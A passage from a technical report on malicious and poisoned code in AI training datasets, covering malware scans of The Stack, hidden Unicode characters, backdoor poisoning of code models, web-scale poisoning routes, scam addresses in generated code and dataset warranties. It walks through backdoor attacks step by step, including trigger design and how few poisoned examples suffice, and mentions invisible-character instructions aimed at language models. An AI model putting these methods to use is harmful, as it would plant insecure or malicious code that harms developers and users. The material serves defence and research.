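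The next step was a malware scan. It used version 1.2 of ClamAV, the scanner that Hugging Face also runs on uploads, with unofficial signatures from the supplier SaneSecurity, as published on 16 November 2023. It left out signatures that SaneSecurity considered likely to cause false positives. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, about 1 in 11,000. A later step removed the code of developers who had asked to be left out.

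The flagged files were mostly text and scripts:

| Language | Potentially malicious files |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 13,281 |
| HTML | 11,336 |
| JavaScript | 10,210 |
| VBScript | 7,947 |
| Logos | 3,283 |
| Markdown | 2,736 |

The most common signature, with 11,876 matches, was for malicious VBScript, a Windows scripting language that can also run inside web pages. Some viruses add a script to every HTML file on an infected computer, so a few of these files may come from developers who unknowingly uploaded infected pages. Two of the ten most common signatures, with 2,389 matches between them, were for spam, so some of the deleted files may have contained only the wording of a junk email.

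C, C++ and Python are not among the ten languages with the most flagged files, so the scan flagged fewer than 547 files in each. For Python, that is fewer than 1 in 100,000 files. These low counts are weak evidence that the languages contain little malware, because antivirus signatures mostly describe malware in the form in which it reaches victims. A trojan written in C reaches them as a compiled program, and a signature for the compiled bytes will not match the source code. The scan probably removed many scripts that were ready to run and left most of the source code of compiled malware.

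False positives matter less to a dataset builder than to a host. Even if all 59,442 alerts had been false, the training set would have lost only 0.009% of its files. A builder can therefore use a more sensitive scanner than a host can. Excluding the error-prone signatures was a cautious choice, and it may have let some malware through to keep a few harmless files.

The scan covered source code, notebooks, and discussions and proposed changes on GitHub. It did not cover software documentation, Stack Overflow answers, Wikipedia, scientific papers or several mathematics and coding datasets. The unscanned sources provided at least 7% of the text for the largest model. Most of this text is ordinary prose, but documentation and Stack Overflow answers also contain code that people copy into their own programs.

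It is less clear which published versions had malware removed. BigCode's *The Stack v2* describes four versions, including a full one with more than three billion files. It also warns that the training data could contain malicious code. One user on Hugging Face asked for confirmation that the lists of training files had gone through malware removal. Lozhkov and colleagues describe scanning only their training set, so anyone who downloads the full version should assume it still contains the flagged files.

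### No documented scan in The Stack v3

The documentation for The Stack v3, released in 2026, does not mention a malware scan. In it, Hugging Face describes how it detected languages and licences, removed near-duplicates, applied quality filters, masked personal data and honoured removal requests, and warns that the dataset "may contain malicious code". According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the team was led by Anton Lozhkov, who was also the lead author of the StarCoder2 paper. The team must have known about the earlier scan, so it either dropped the step or left it out of the description.

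The new collection is much larger. Its training version has 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories, as they stood in August 2025. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* covers the unfiltered version, which has about 15.6 billion file entries with their contents. If these entries matched malware signatures at the same rate as the files in version 2, a scan would flag about 1.4 million. This is only a rough estimate, because the unfiltered version keeps duplicates.

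Hugging Face routinely scans uploads with ClamAV, but this is a poor substitute for scanning the code before packing it, because ClamAV may not scan the contents of compressed Parquet files. Users who want the protection that version 2 had should extract and scan the source files, or at least those in the languages they plan to use.

### Payloads that quality filters remove

Code collections contain a lot of material that is of little use for teaching a model to program, such as images stored as text and long lists of numbers. Filters that remove this material also catch some malicious payloads, because attackers often encode a program as text to hide it inside a script.

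Suppose a Python script contains a 3,000-byte malicious program in Base64, an encoding that represents any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. The encoded program has 4,000 characters, split into 53 lines of at most 76 characters. The filters for The Stack v2 would treat the script as follows:

1. Line length. For most languages, Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with more than 100,000 lines, an average line of more than 100 characters or any line of more than 1,000. The script's lines are short, so it passes.
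2. Automatic generation. They removed files that a code classifier identified as machine-generated, or that had a phrase such as "automatically generated" in the first five lines. The script has no such phrase and looks handwritten, so it passes.
3. Share of letters. They removed files in which fewer than 25% of the characters were letters. Of the 64 main symbols in Base64, 52 are letters, so roughly 80% of the encoded program consists of letters and the script passes again.
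4. Encoded data. They searched for unbroken runs of at least 64 Base64 characters, ignoring line breaks. They removed a file if a run was longer than 1,024 characters or if the matches made up more than half of the file. The encoded program is one run of about 4,000 characters, so the filter removes the script.

The same program would fail at step 1 if it were on a single line. It would fail at step 3 if it were written as a list of decimal numbers, because the script would have hardly any letters. In an HTML file, it could pass step 1 on a single line because the limit for HTML is 100,000 characters, but step 4 would remove it.

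A short encoded command inside a long script can pass all four filtering steps, and so can a web shell written as ordinary code. The filters measure only what a file looks like, so they also remove harmless scripts that contain an encoded logo or font. The filters are useful alongside a malware scan but cannot replace one. The Stack v3 uses the same filters with small changes.

Both collections also exclude binary files, and therefore most compiled malware. Version 2 dropped files that its language detector identified as pickles, and the program that collected version 3 skipped symbolic links. These exclusions mainly kept useless material out of the training data, but they also prevent several attacks that threaten people who load other datasets.

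### Characters that hide what a program does

A malicious program can also look harmless on a screen. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems, gives every character a number called a code point. Some code points are invisible instructions about how to display the text around them. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, for example, so Unicode has characters that change the direction of a passage. If the letters "abc" stand between a character that forces right-to-left display and one that ends it, the screen shows "cba" but the file still stores "abc".

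Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* that attackers can use Unicode's bidirectional control characters to make a program look different from what it does. Compilers usually reject these characters in the middle of code, but most accept them inside comments and quoted text. An attacker can put them there to rearrange the displayed line so that it still looks like valid code.

One of Boucher and Anderson's examples is a Python function that appears to subtract 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. The reader sees a comment describing the function, followed by the subtraction. In the stored text, however, the comment ends earlier than it seems to, and the word "return" that appears to be part of it is an instruction. The function stops there, so Alice still has 100. Other examples hide a security check inside a comment, or make a comparison fail by adding text that looks like a comment.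 The attack worked in all 12 languages they tried.

Many compilers, code editors and code-sharing sites added defences after Boucher and Anderson reported the problem. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still lists it as a threat to people who use AI coding agents, because they might approve a command that differs from the one on the screen.

A model trains on characters in their stored order, which can differ from the order displayed on screen. Someone inspecting a sample of a dataset could therefore approve a function that appears to update Alice's balance, while the model learns from one that does not. None of the quality filters in The Stack v2 checks for hidden characters. The encoded-data filter searches for Unicode escapes, but those represent code points in visible letters and digits.

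Invisible characters can also carry instructions to a language model. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models follow such instructions and found that the risk was greater when a model had tools, because it could use them to decode the hidden text. A builder who uses an AI agent to screen a dataset should therefore remove hidden messages from the copy the agent reads.

### Finding hidden characters by code point

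A program can find these characters easily because it reads their numeric codes and ignores how they are displayed. The table lists some that a scan should look for, including the backspace character, which *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes as a way to hide code.

| Characters | Code points | Possible misuse | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction controls | U+202A to U+202E, U+2066 to U+2069 | Display code in a different order | Text that mixes English with Hebrew or Arabic |
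| Direction marks | U+200E, U+200F | Make symbols appear reversed or in the wrong place | Correct display of code with Hebrew or Arabic names |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Makes two texts that look identical differ | Line breaks in languages written without spaces |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | Same as above | Persian, Indic scripts and emoji |
| Unusual line breaks | U+0085, U+2028 | Make code look like a comment, or the reverse | Text from systems that use them |
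| Backspace | U+0008 | Hides earlier characters on some displays | Almost none in source code |
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Hidden messages to language models | A few flag emoji |

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters, of which 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Whether a character is visible can depend on the program displaying the text, so viewing a sample in one program is not a reliable check for hidden characters.

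The scan should run on the original file, because cleaning the file first removes evidence of concealed content. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and recording every character that the cleaning removed.

A scan can check how direction controls are used as well as whether they are present. Most of them open a passage that another character should close. Boucher and Anderson recommend rejecting any comment or quoted text that ends with such a passage still open. A legitimate Hebrew comment can then keep its direction controls, as long as they don't affect the code outside it.

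Some code is disguised using only ordinary visible letters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives the example of a program that seems to fill a whole table with zeros but fills only a diagonal. One of its variables is named with the Latin letter "i" and another with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter "і". Neither character is suspicious by itself, so a scan has to look for similar names or mixed alphabets.

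However, names that mix alphabets are often harmless. A Russian programmer might reasonably name something HTTPОтвет, which joins a Latin abbreviation to the Russian word for "response". The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends checking the parts of a name separately. This check would accept HTTPОтвет as long as all the letters of the Russian word are Cyrillic.

### Why builders should not simply delete them

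Deleting every character in the table would damage text in many languages. In Persian, the zero-width non-joiner keeps certain letters apart within a word, so removing it causes spelling mistakes. Some Indic scripts need the zero-width joiner to form the right letter shapes. Many emoji are also sequences linked by joiners, and without them a family emoji would appear as separate people. A model trained on the resulting text would learn these errors and probably reproduce them, which would mostly harm people whose languages already have less training data than English.

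Code that contains Hebrew or Arabic can also become harder to read even when nobody intends to deceive. The Unicode Consortium shows a line of code in which a translated message and a variable name appear in the wrong order. A correctly placed direction mark fixes the display, so the consortium opposes a ban on these marks and recommends tools that remove unnecessary ones and insert the correct ones.

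Deleting the direction controls also leaves the attack in place. If a builder strips them from the function that handles Alice's balance, the early "return" becomes visible on screen, but the function still stops there. The model would learn the same faulty code, and the builder would have deleted the best sign of tampering.

Screening works better with separate rules for different characters. Tag characters and backspaces have so little use in source code that a builder can reject code files that contain them. In ordinary prose, the builder can remove the characters and keep the text. Unclosed direction controls in code justify setting the file aside for inspection. Joiners should stay unless they appear in a strange place, such as the middle of an English word or a long sequence with no visible text. Many odd characters have ordinary causes. *MASCOT-Android* reports that about 60 of 5,000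 README files had become garbled, and attributes this to encoding and compatibility problems.

### Code that is vulnerable but not malicious

Malicious code is written to cause harm, whereas vulnerable code is written for a legitimate purpose but contains a mistake that an attacker can exploit. The flawed versions of PyArrow were vulnerable, for example, while a Parquet file made to exploit them would be malicious. Antivirus signatures find only malicious code, so The Stack v2 could pass a malware scan and still contain thousands of known security flaws.

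Jahanshahi and Mockus, in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for these flaws by checking whether anyone had later corrected the same files. They used World of Code, a research archive that records the history of nearly all public code. Their method works like this:

1. Take the hash of a file in The Stack v2 and find the same version in World of Code.
2. Look for later changes to that version in any public project, because programmers often copy files from each other and only some of them install the corrections.
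3. Read the note that the programmer wrote about each change. If it contains a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw, count the older version as vulnerable.

They applied this to a version of the dataset that BigCode had filtered and reduced to 17 programming languages. Of its 87 million files, 19,944 (about 1 in 4,400) had a newer version that fixed a known security flaw. The notes covered 6,947 different flaws. By this measure, known vulnerable files were more than twice as common as the files that ClamAV had flagged, although the two counts used different methods and different sets of files.

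The true number of vulnerable files is probably much higher, because many programmers fix flaws without giving the CVE number and some flaws have not been discovered. Some files are also wrongly counted as vulnerable, because a programmer who fixes a flaw may change unaffected files at the same time. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 randomly chosen changes from their wider search for bug fixes and found three that were not clearly fixes.

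The study did not test whether a model trained on these files writes less secure code. Some of the mistakes seem likely to carry over, because models learn by imitating their examples.

The best remedy for vulnerable code is to replace the file with its corrected version, which loses nothing. This doesn't work for malware such as a password stealer, which has no corrected version. Half of the updates that Jahanshahi and Mockus found dated from June 2020 or earlier, more than three years before BigCode's copy of the code was made. Replacement would also help with ordinary bugs. About 10% of the files in the smaller version of the dataset had a newer version, and roughly one in seven of those had changed as part of a fix.

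Reading code does not always reveal whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental. Boucher and Anderson mention an attempt to plant a backdoor in an operating system by replacing "==", which compares two values, with "=", which changes one. Programmers often make the same mistake by accident. Experienced developers caught this one, but a malware scanner would have had nothing to match, and the file's history would help only after somebody had fixed the flaw.

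## Training examples that teach a model to write harmful code

A poisoned training example does harm only after a model has learned from it and somebody uses code that the model wrote. The example does not run on the computer of the person who downloads it, so isolating the loader or converting the file to Parquet gives no protection.

### From a poisoned file to an insecure suggestion

In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues poisoned models that suggest code to programmers. One test involved websites built with Flask, a popular Python tool. These sites often display text that a visitor typed, such as a name. Flask's usual function for this, render_template, neutralises any web code in the text by default, but a direct call to Jinja2, the template tool also involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, does not.

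An attack based on this difference would go as follows:

1. The attacker takes real Flask files from public repositories and replaces the safe call with the direct one. The programs still work.
2. The attacker publishes the altered files. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including new repositories, proposed changes to popular projects and posts on programming forums. Attackers can also inflate a repository's stars to make it look popular.
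3. A dataset builder collects the files along with thousands of others. They contain no malware, so an antivirus scan passes them.
4. A developer fine-tunes a model on the dataset, which means giving an already trained model further training on more specialised examples. Each poisoned file makes the model slightly more likely to produce the direct call after code that looks like a Flask page.
5. A programmer starts writing a similar page and asks the model to finish it. The model suggests the direct call. The page works, so the programmer keeps it.
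6. Someone enters a small script instead of a name. The site puts the script into a page, and it runs in the browser of anyone who opens that page. It can then steal the cookies that keep them logged in.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this flaw and three others on a model with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 were poisoned. For each unfinished program, they asked the model for ten suggestions. On average, 42% of the programs received at least one suggestion containing the intended flaw. The poisoned models did about as well on a standard programming test as the model had before fine-tuning.

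The Flask page was the hardest of the four to attack, probably because the direct call is so rare that the model had hardly been trained on it. The model needed less training to suggest another of the flaws, an unsafe way of sending files to visitors, which it already suggested for 12.5% of the programs before it was poisoned.

The attack worked almost as well when the researchers put the poisoned code inside comments, which code checkers usually ignore. In a third version, they left part of the dangerous call out of every poisoned file, so the complete payload never appeared in the dataset. The model learned to fill in the missing part from the programmer's own code, but this succeeded for only about 20% of the programs.

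### What sets the behaviour off

A trigger is a feature of the input that makes a poisoned model misbehave. The model acts normally without it, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. In the Flask example, the trigger is the task itself, so the programmer supplies it unknowingly.

Other triggers have to come from the attacker. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, studied models that summarise code. One trigger was a line that never runs because it requires 1 to be less than 0. They added this line to some training functions and replaced those functions' descriptions with a sentence about loading training data safely. The poisoned model then tended to give the same description to any function containing the line. An attacker could include the line in malicious code submitted to a software project, and a reviewer who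 relied on the summary might accept it.

A trigger can also be a general idea, with no particular word or line to search for. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as the trigger. Mada fine-tuned five openly available models to repair security flaws, in most cases on 2,500 examples. In 802 of these, the repair changed a kernel file and added a line that printed "Hacked". The rest were clean, and many came from other operating systems and C programs, so the models learned to distinguish Linux from similar code.

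All five models added the line, which was harmless, in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. Most of the kernel tests used files that were not in the training data. The experiment shows how precisely an attacker can aim a backdoor. It doesn't show how few poisoned examples are enough to create one, because almost a third of the training examples were poisoned. Mada works for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools.

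### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

A study published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged researchers' earlier assumption that attackers had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That requirement would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

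Anthropic began each of these documents with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then added the trigger, which was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was for the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training data.

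The study shows that adding clean text does not necessarily dilute a backdoor. The models learned only to produce gibberish, so the study does not show that 250 documents can teach a model to write malicious code. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result applies to larger models or to backdoors in code, which earlier research had found harder to create. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

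Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the Llama model's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Experiments on code have produced less consistent results. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set but kept the same 160 poisoned files, the success rate of their simplest attack fell only from 42% to 36%. Wang and colleagues found a much sharper drop. With 20 poisoned functions among 300,000, their best combination of model and trigger worked 83% of the time. With 20 among 454,451, no combination worked more than about 14% of the time, and most almost never worked.

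Wang and colleagues' training settings also favoured the attacker. Their models usually learned from one example at a time, while many developers use larger batches. When 0.1% of the examples were poisoned, increasing the batch size from 1 to 32 reduced the attack's average success rate from over 80% to under 5%.

A builder should still assume that a few hundred examples could be enough, and that they might come from very few sources, since half of the repositories in the dataset that Wang and colleagues used contributed at least 20 functions each. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, that attackers can use fewer examples if they choose carefully which ones to poison.

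### Getting poison into a web-collected dataset

Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to get poisoned documents into a training set than to write enough of them. Attackers can get them into datasets collected from the web in two well-studied ways.

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains that a dataset links to, so that users download something other than what the curator saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of captioned images (40,000 or 70,000 images, respectively). A dataset that listed the addresses of code files would have the same weakness.

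In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes a source just before a snapshot of it is saved. Wikipedia saves a copy of its articles twice a month, at known times, so a malicious edit made just beforehand will remain in the saved copy even if an editor reverses it minutes later. According to the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also issued, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that this would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Both figures describe a possible attack rather than one that took place.

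Hashes are a good defence against split-view poisoning. The curator records a hash of each file when creating the list, and users discard any download whose hash does not match. This also discards harmless files that a website's owner has changed, such as resized pictures. Hashes do not help if the file was already poisoned when the curator recorded its hash.

For snapshots, the NSA recommends saving articles in random order or freezing edits long enough for people to review them, but neither helps if the reviewers miss a subtle change.

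General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted earlier copy to compare with. The NSA suggests accepting information only if many websites agree on it, for example when the same caption appears with the same picture. This would work less well for code, because programmers may have copied an insecure program hundreds of times, while a good new one may exist in only one place.

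### Scam addresses in generated code

In November 2024, a ChatGPT user asked for a program to buy cryptocurrency through the trading site pump.fun. The program sent the private key for the user's wallet to a scam address, and the user lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running it. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scammers had posted instructions for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. The fake service met a need because pump.fun had no official service for programs to use.

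To find out how common the problem was, Chen and colleagues had language models write ordinary programming requests based on the text of known scam websites. They gave these requests to four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. About 4.2% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The rate in everyday programming is presumably much lower, since few requests resemble the text of a scam site.

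The researchers then selected 1,377 requests that had produced malicious addresses from all four models, and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a malicious program for 12.9% of the requests, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 did so for 47.3%, the highest. About a quarter of the requests mentioned a scam site by name, but leaving these out hardly changed the range (13.8% to 48.8%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused 40% of the requests.

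Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learned these addresses from scam material in their training data. That is probably true of many of the addresses, but the researchers did not inspect the data. A model could also invent a plausible address that a scammer had already registered, and removing scam pages from a dataset would not prevent that.

### Why signatures do not help

A signature scan relies on patterns that appear in malicious files but rarely in harmless ones, and poisoned code often contains none. For example, one attack by Aghakhani and colleagues taught the model to use send_file, a normal Flask function that becomes dangerous if visitors can choose which file it sends. The researchers found this payload 504 times in 18,310 public repositories. A signature for it would flag all of those uses, including any harmless ones. Hash matching also fails, because the attacker's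 altered file is new and will not be in any database.

Builders who know the exact payload can search for it as text, including in comments. This would catch a simple attack but could miss one that omits part of the payload.

Scam addresses are easier to search for because a known address is the same wherever it appears. A builder can compare every address in a dataset with public blocklists, but these lists are incomplete. Chen and colleagues reported 62 scam domains that one major list had missed and later added.

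### Screening the examples

Deduplication, the removal of near-copies, works against attackers who plant many versions of the same file, and many builders already do it to improve their data. Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files from only 10 originals, so a filter that kept one version of each would leave 10. They did not measure this defence, and they point out that an attacker can make the copies less alike. Deduplication would probably miss the 250 documents in the Anthropic study, since each had a different opening and different random text. A filter for gibberish should catch those documents easily, but it would not catch insecure code that is otherwise well written.

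**Outlier detection.** This method looks for examples that a trained model represents differently from the rest. The best-known version, spectral signatures, works like this:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Record the numbers that the model uses internally to represent each example.
3. Find the direction in which these numbers vary most.
4. Remove the examples that lie furthest along it.

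Spectral signatures can work well if the poisoned examples share an unusual trigger, because the trigger makes them resemble each other and differ from everything else. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested the method on poison with no such trigger. The dataset had 1,200 examples, each with a description and a piece of Python code. In 60 of them, Improta kept the normal description but used code with a security flaw. The table compares Semgrep, a program that searches code for known types of mistake, with spectral signatures on three models. The spectral figures are approximate because they are calculated from rounded rates.

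| Screen | Poisoned examples found (of 60) | Clean examples flagged (of 1,140) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 35 | 80 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | about 17 | about 105 |
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | about 6 | about 115 |
| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | about 5 | about 65 |

Improta also tried activation clustering, which sorts examples into two groups according to how the model responds to them. It was very unreliable. On a dataset with no poisoned examples, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples.

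Even an obvious trigger is hard to find if only a few examples contain it. Wang and colleagues applied spectral signatures to one dataset with 8 poisoned examples among 10,000 and another with 20 among 300,000, and the method found none of them. The test was demanding because the method could flag only 12 examples in the first dataset and 30 in the second, one and a half times the number poisoned. But letting it flag thousands would remove a lot of clean data and still not guarantee finding the poisoned examples.

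A simpler way to find outliers is to look for code that seems unnatural. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) describes training a small language model on a few clean programs so that it learns which tokens usually follow each other. Tokens that the model rates as unlikely may be triggers. This method suits strange lines and variable names, but the model would not rate an insecure call as unlikely if programmers often use it. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) warns that removing only the suspicious tokens can also break a program, because the method may delete keywords or punctuation.

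**Code analysis.** Semgrep did best in Improta's comparison but still missed 25 of the 60 poisoned examples. It found every poisoned file in the simplest version of Aghakhani and colleagues' Flask attack. However, they used a rule written for the exact call in that attack, while a builder usually has to rely on general rules.

When Improta's dataset contained no poisoned examples, Semgrep flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples. At the same rates, a dataset with a million clean examples and 250 poisoned ones would produce about 76,000 false alarms and 146 correct ones. A builder could delete everything Semgrep flagged, which would remove less than 8% of the data and probably some accidental security flaws.

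About 104 poisoned examples would remain. This partial removal could matter, because 250 documents were enough in the Anthropic study and 100 were not. But an attacker who expected the screening could upload more examples.

Code analysis does little to detect poisoned code that has no security flaw. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes poison that code owners can add to their own programs to spoil models trained on them without permission. The poisoned programs still work normally, and on 984 examples the code checker CodeQL gave the same warnings for the clean and poisoned versions. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the poison, but making it more sensitive caused it to flag clean code too, in some cases all of it.

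**Review by a language model.** A language model could in principle notice that an ordinary function is unsafe in a particular program, which signature matching cannot do. Chen and colleagues made the closest measurements, but they checked generated programs rather than training data. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, flagged 8.4% of 3,452 programs containing malicious addresses, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. These tools mainly look for content such as threats and hate speech, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model that reviews code for security would perform.

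Giving a model a more specific task helped. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check every address in its own code, the share of malicious programs fell from 50% to 29%. Newer models may do better, but hidden instructions in the examples could still mislead the reviewer.

### Testing the trained model

Dataset users can also test the model after training, but ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Mada's models repaired the original flaw correctly in every test, even when they also added the extra line. To find a backdoor, a test has to include its trigger, which the tester usually doesn't know.

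Users should therefore test a model on the kind of work they will give it. A company that develops the Linux kernel would have found Mada's backdoor on its first test, while one that builds websites would probably never have found it but would not have been harmed by it. This approach works less well if the trigger is a rare phrase the attacker plans to supply later, or if the backdoor adds a subtle flaw that reviewers overlook.

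Insecure suggestions do not prove that someone poisoned the model, because models also learn insecure patterns from careless programmers' code, as the unsafe file-sending example shows. Comparing the model with an earlier version can help identify the source of a flaw, since one that appears only after fine-tuning probably came from the new data.

Removing a backdoor is difficult even for someone who knows it exists. Aghakhani and colleagues tried fine-pruning, which removes parts of the model that are mostly inactive on clean code and then trains the rest on clean examples. After ten rounds of training on 10,000 clean files, the success rate of their simplest attack on the file-sending task fell from 80% to 55%. They then repeated the fine-pruning with 10 poisoned files among the 10,000. After three rounds the attack worked as well as before, and after ten it still succeeded 65% of the time.

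Checking generated code is more practical, because the user does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing every web address in generated code with lists of known scams before the user sees the code. They knew of no major model provider that did this at the time. Programmers can also run tools such as Semgrep on the suggestions they accept. These tools catch some flaws, whether the model learned them from an attacker or a careless programmer.

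## What providers promise dataset users about malicious code

Most dataset providers make no promise about malicious code, and a few expressly refuse to make one. The user therefore usually pays for the damage if a payload gets past the scanners. Some published agreements do include a promise, but usually only to take reasonable care, which a provider can do and still deliver a malicious file.

### The parts of a malicious-code warranty

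Suppose a provider promises that, to its knowledge, the data contained no malicious code on delivery, that it scanned the data beforehand, and that it will replace any infected file. A user who finds a payload and wants to rely on this promise has to deal with each part of it:

1. The definition. The payload has to be "malicious code" in the sense of the contract.
2. The standard. The user has to show that the provider knew about the payload, which is hard to prove.
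3. The scan. If the provider did scan the data, the user may have to argue that the scan was inadequate.
4. The moment. The payload has to have been in the files when the provider delivered them.
5. The remedy. Even if the user proves everything else, a clean copy of the file does not pay for investigators or lost work.

### What counts as malicious code

Published agreements define malicious code in at least three ways.

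LIBLICENSE's *Warranties; Indemnities; Limitations on Warranties*, a guide for libraries that license databases, contains a sample disclaimer about harm from "a computer virus, worm, time bomb, logic bomb or other such computer program". A warranty could use the same list of program types.

The Standard Contract for AWS Marketplace defines malicious code as viruses, trojans, worms, spyware, adware and other harmful code "designed or used for" purposes such as unauthorised access to information in the product or harm to any system. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers this contract to software sellers and buyers. It has a separate Data Subscription Agreement for data, according to its *Standardized contracts*.

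The third, Expana's *Data Supply Agreement Terms and Conditions* (2026), defines malicious code by its effect. A "Virus" is "any thing or device", including a file, that may impair the operation of software, hardware, networks or data, or make the user's experience worse. The terms are unusual because Expana, which deals in commodity price data, wrote them as the buyer, for its own suppliers.

The table applies these definitions to four payloads. The answers are readings of the wording, and a court might disagree with some of them.

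| Payload | List of program types | Harmful purpose (AWS) | Harmful effect (Expana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading script that steals passwords | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Malware source code stored as text | Doubtful | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| HDF5 reference to a secret file | Not covered | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Poisoned example that teaches insecure code | Not covered | Doubtful | Probably covered |

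The loading script is the easiest case. AWS's definition includes spyware and trojans. The library clause lists neither, but a password stealer is probably an "other such computer program". A script that quietly copies passwords is a slightly awkward fit for Expana's definition because everything on the machine still works. However, Expana gives trojans as an example of a virus, so the supplier would have trouble arguing that a trojan doesn't count.

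A definition of malicious code can cover malware stored as text, even though loading the text is harmless. A virus is designed to do harm whether or not anyone runs it, so if the provider of a large code collection such as CodeParrot promised that the data contained nothing of the kind AWS describes, the promise would be false from the start. Expana's definition is less likely to cover such text, because the text can't impair anything until someone extracts and runs it, but the word "may" in the definition makes this arguable.

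The most worrying gap is the HDF5 reference, which a list of program types doesn't cover because it is a file path. AWS's definition covers unauthorised disclosure of information "within the Product", but the secrets that leaked from Hugging Face were on Hugging Face's own worker. Expana's definition is broad enough to include a path but requires some kind of impairment, which copying a secret doesn't cause. Expana separately defines "Vulnerability" as a weakness in software or hardware, but the weakness at Hugging Face was in the worker, not in the file.

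Expana's wording probably covers a poisoned example, because a model is software and a poisoned example makes it work worse. But a mislabelled photograph can also make a model work worse, and Expana expressly declines to promise accurate data elsewhere in the same terms, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading.

A contract could avoid most of these problems by stating what must not happen when someone opens the files. For instance, the provider could promise that reading the dataset with a named program will not run instructions from the files, open anything outside the dataset or contact another machine. This would cover the loading script and the HDF5 reference but not the malware stored as text, and poisoned examples would need a separate clause.

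### How firm the promise is

Suppose a dataset contains a new password stealer that no scanner recognises, and the provider has no idea that it is there. Whether the provider has broken its promise depends on a few words:

- If the provider promised that the data contains no malicious code, it has broken the promise. Its ignorance is no excuse.
- If it promised this only "to its knowledge", it has kept the promise.
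- If it promised to follow good practice, it has kept the promise as long as it took sensible precautions.
- If it promised to deal with known viruses, it has kept the promise until the stealer becomes known.

The knowledge version already appears in data contracts, although for other risks. In TidyAnalytics' *Data Product License Agreement* (2026), the terms of an American data seller, the provider promises that to its knowledge the data does not infringe anyone's intellectual property. In Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, a template for sharing training data, the provider promises that it is "not aware of" restrictions that would prevent the planned use. (The title refers to openly available models and has nothing to do with the company OpenAI.)

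A promise limited to what the provider knows suits legal restrictions, which a provider often can't discover by searching, but it suits malware less well. A provider who never scans its files will rarely know that one is infected, and so will rarely break the promise. A user who can't get an absolute promise should at least ask for one based on what the provider knows after a specified check.

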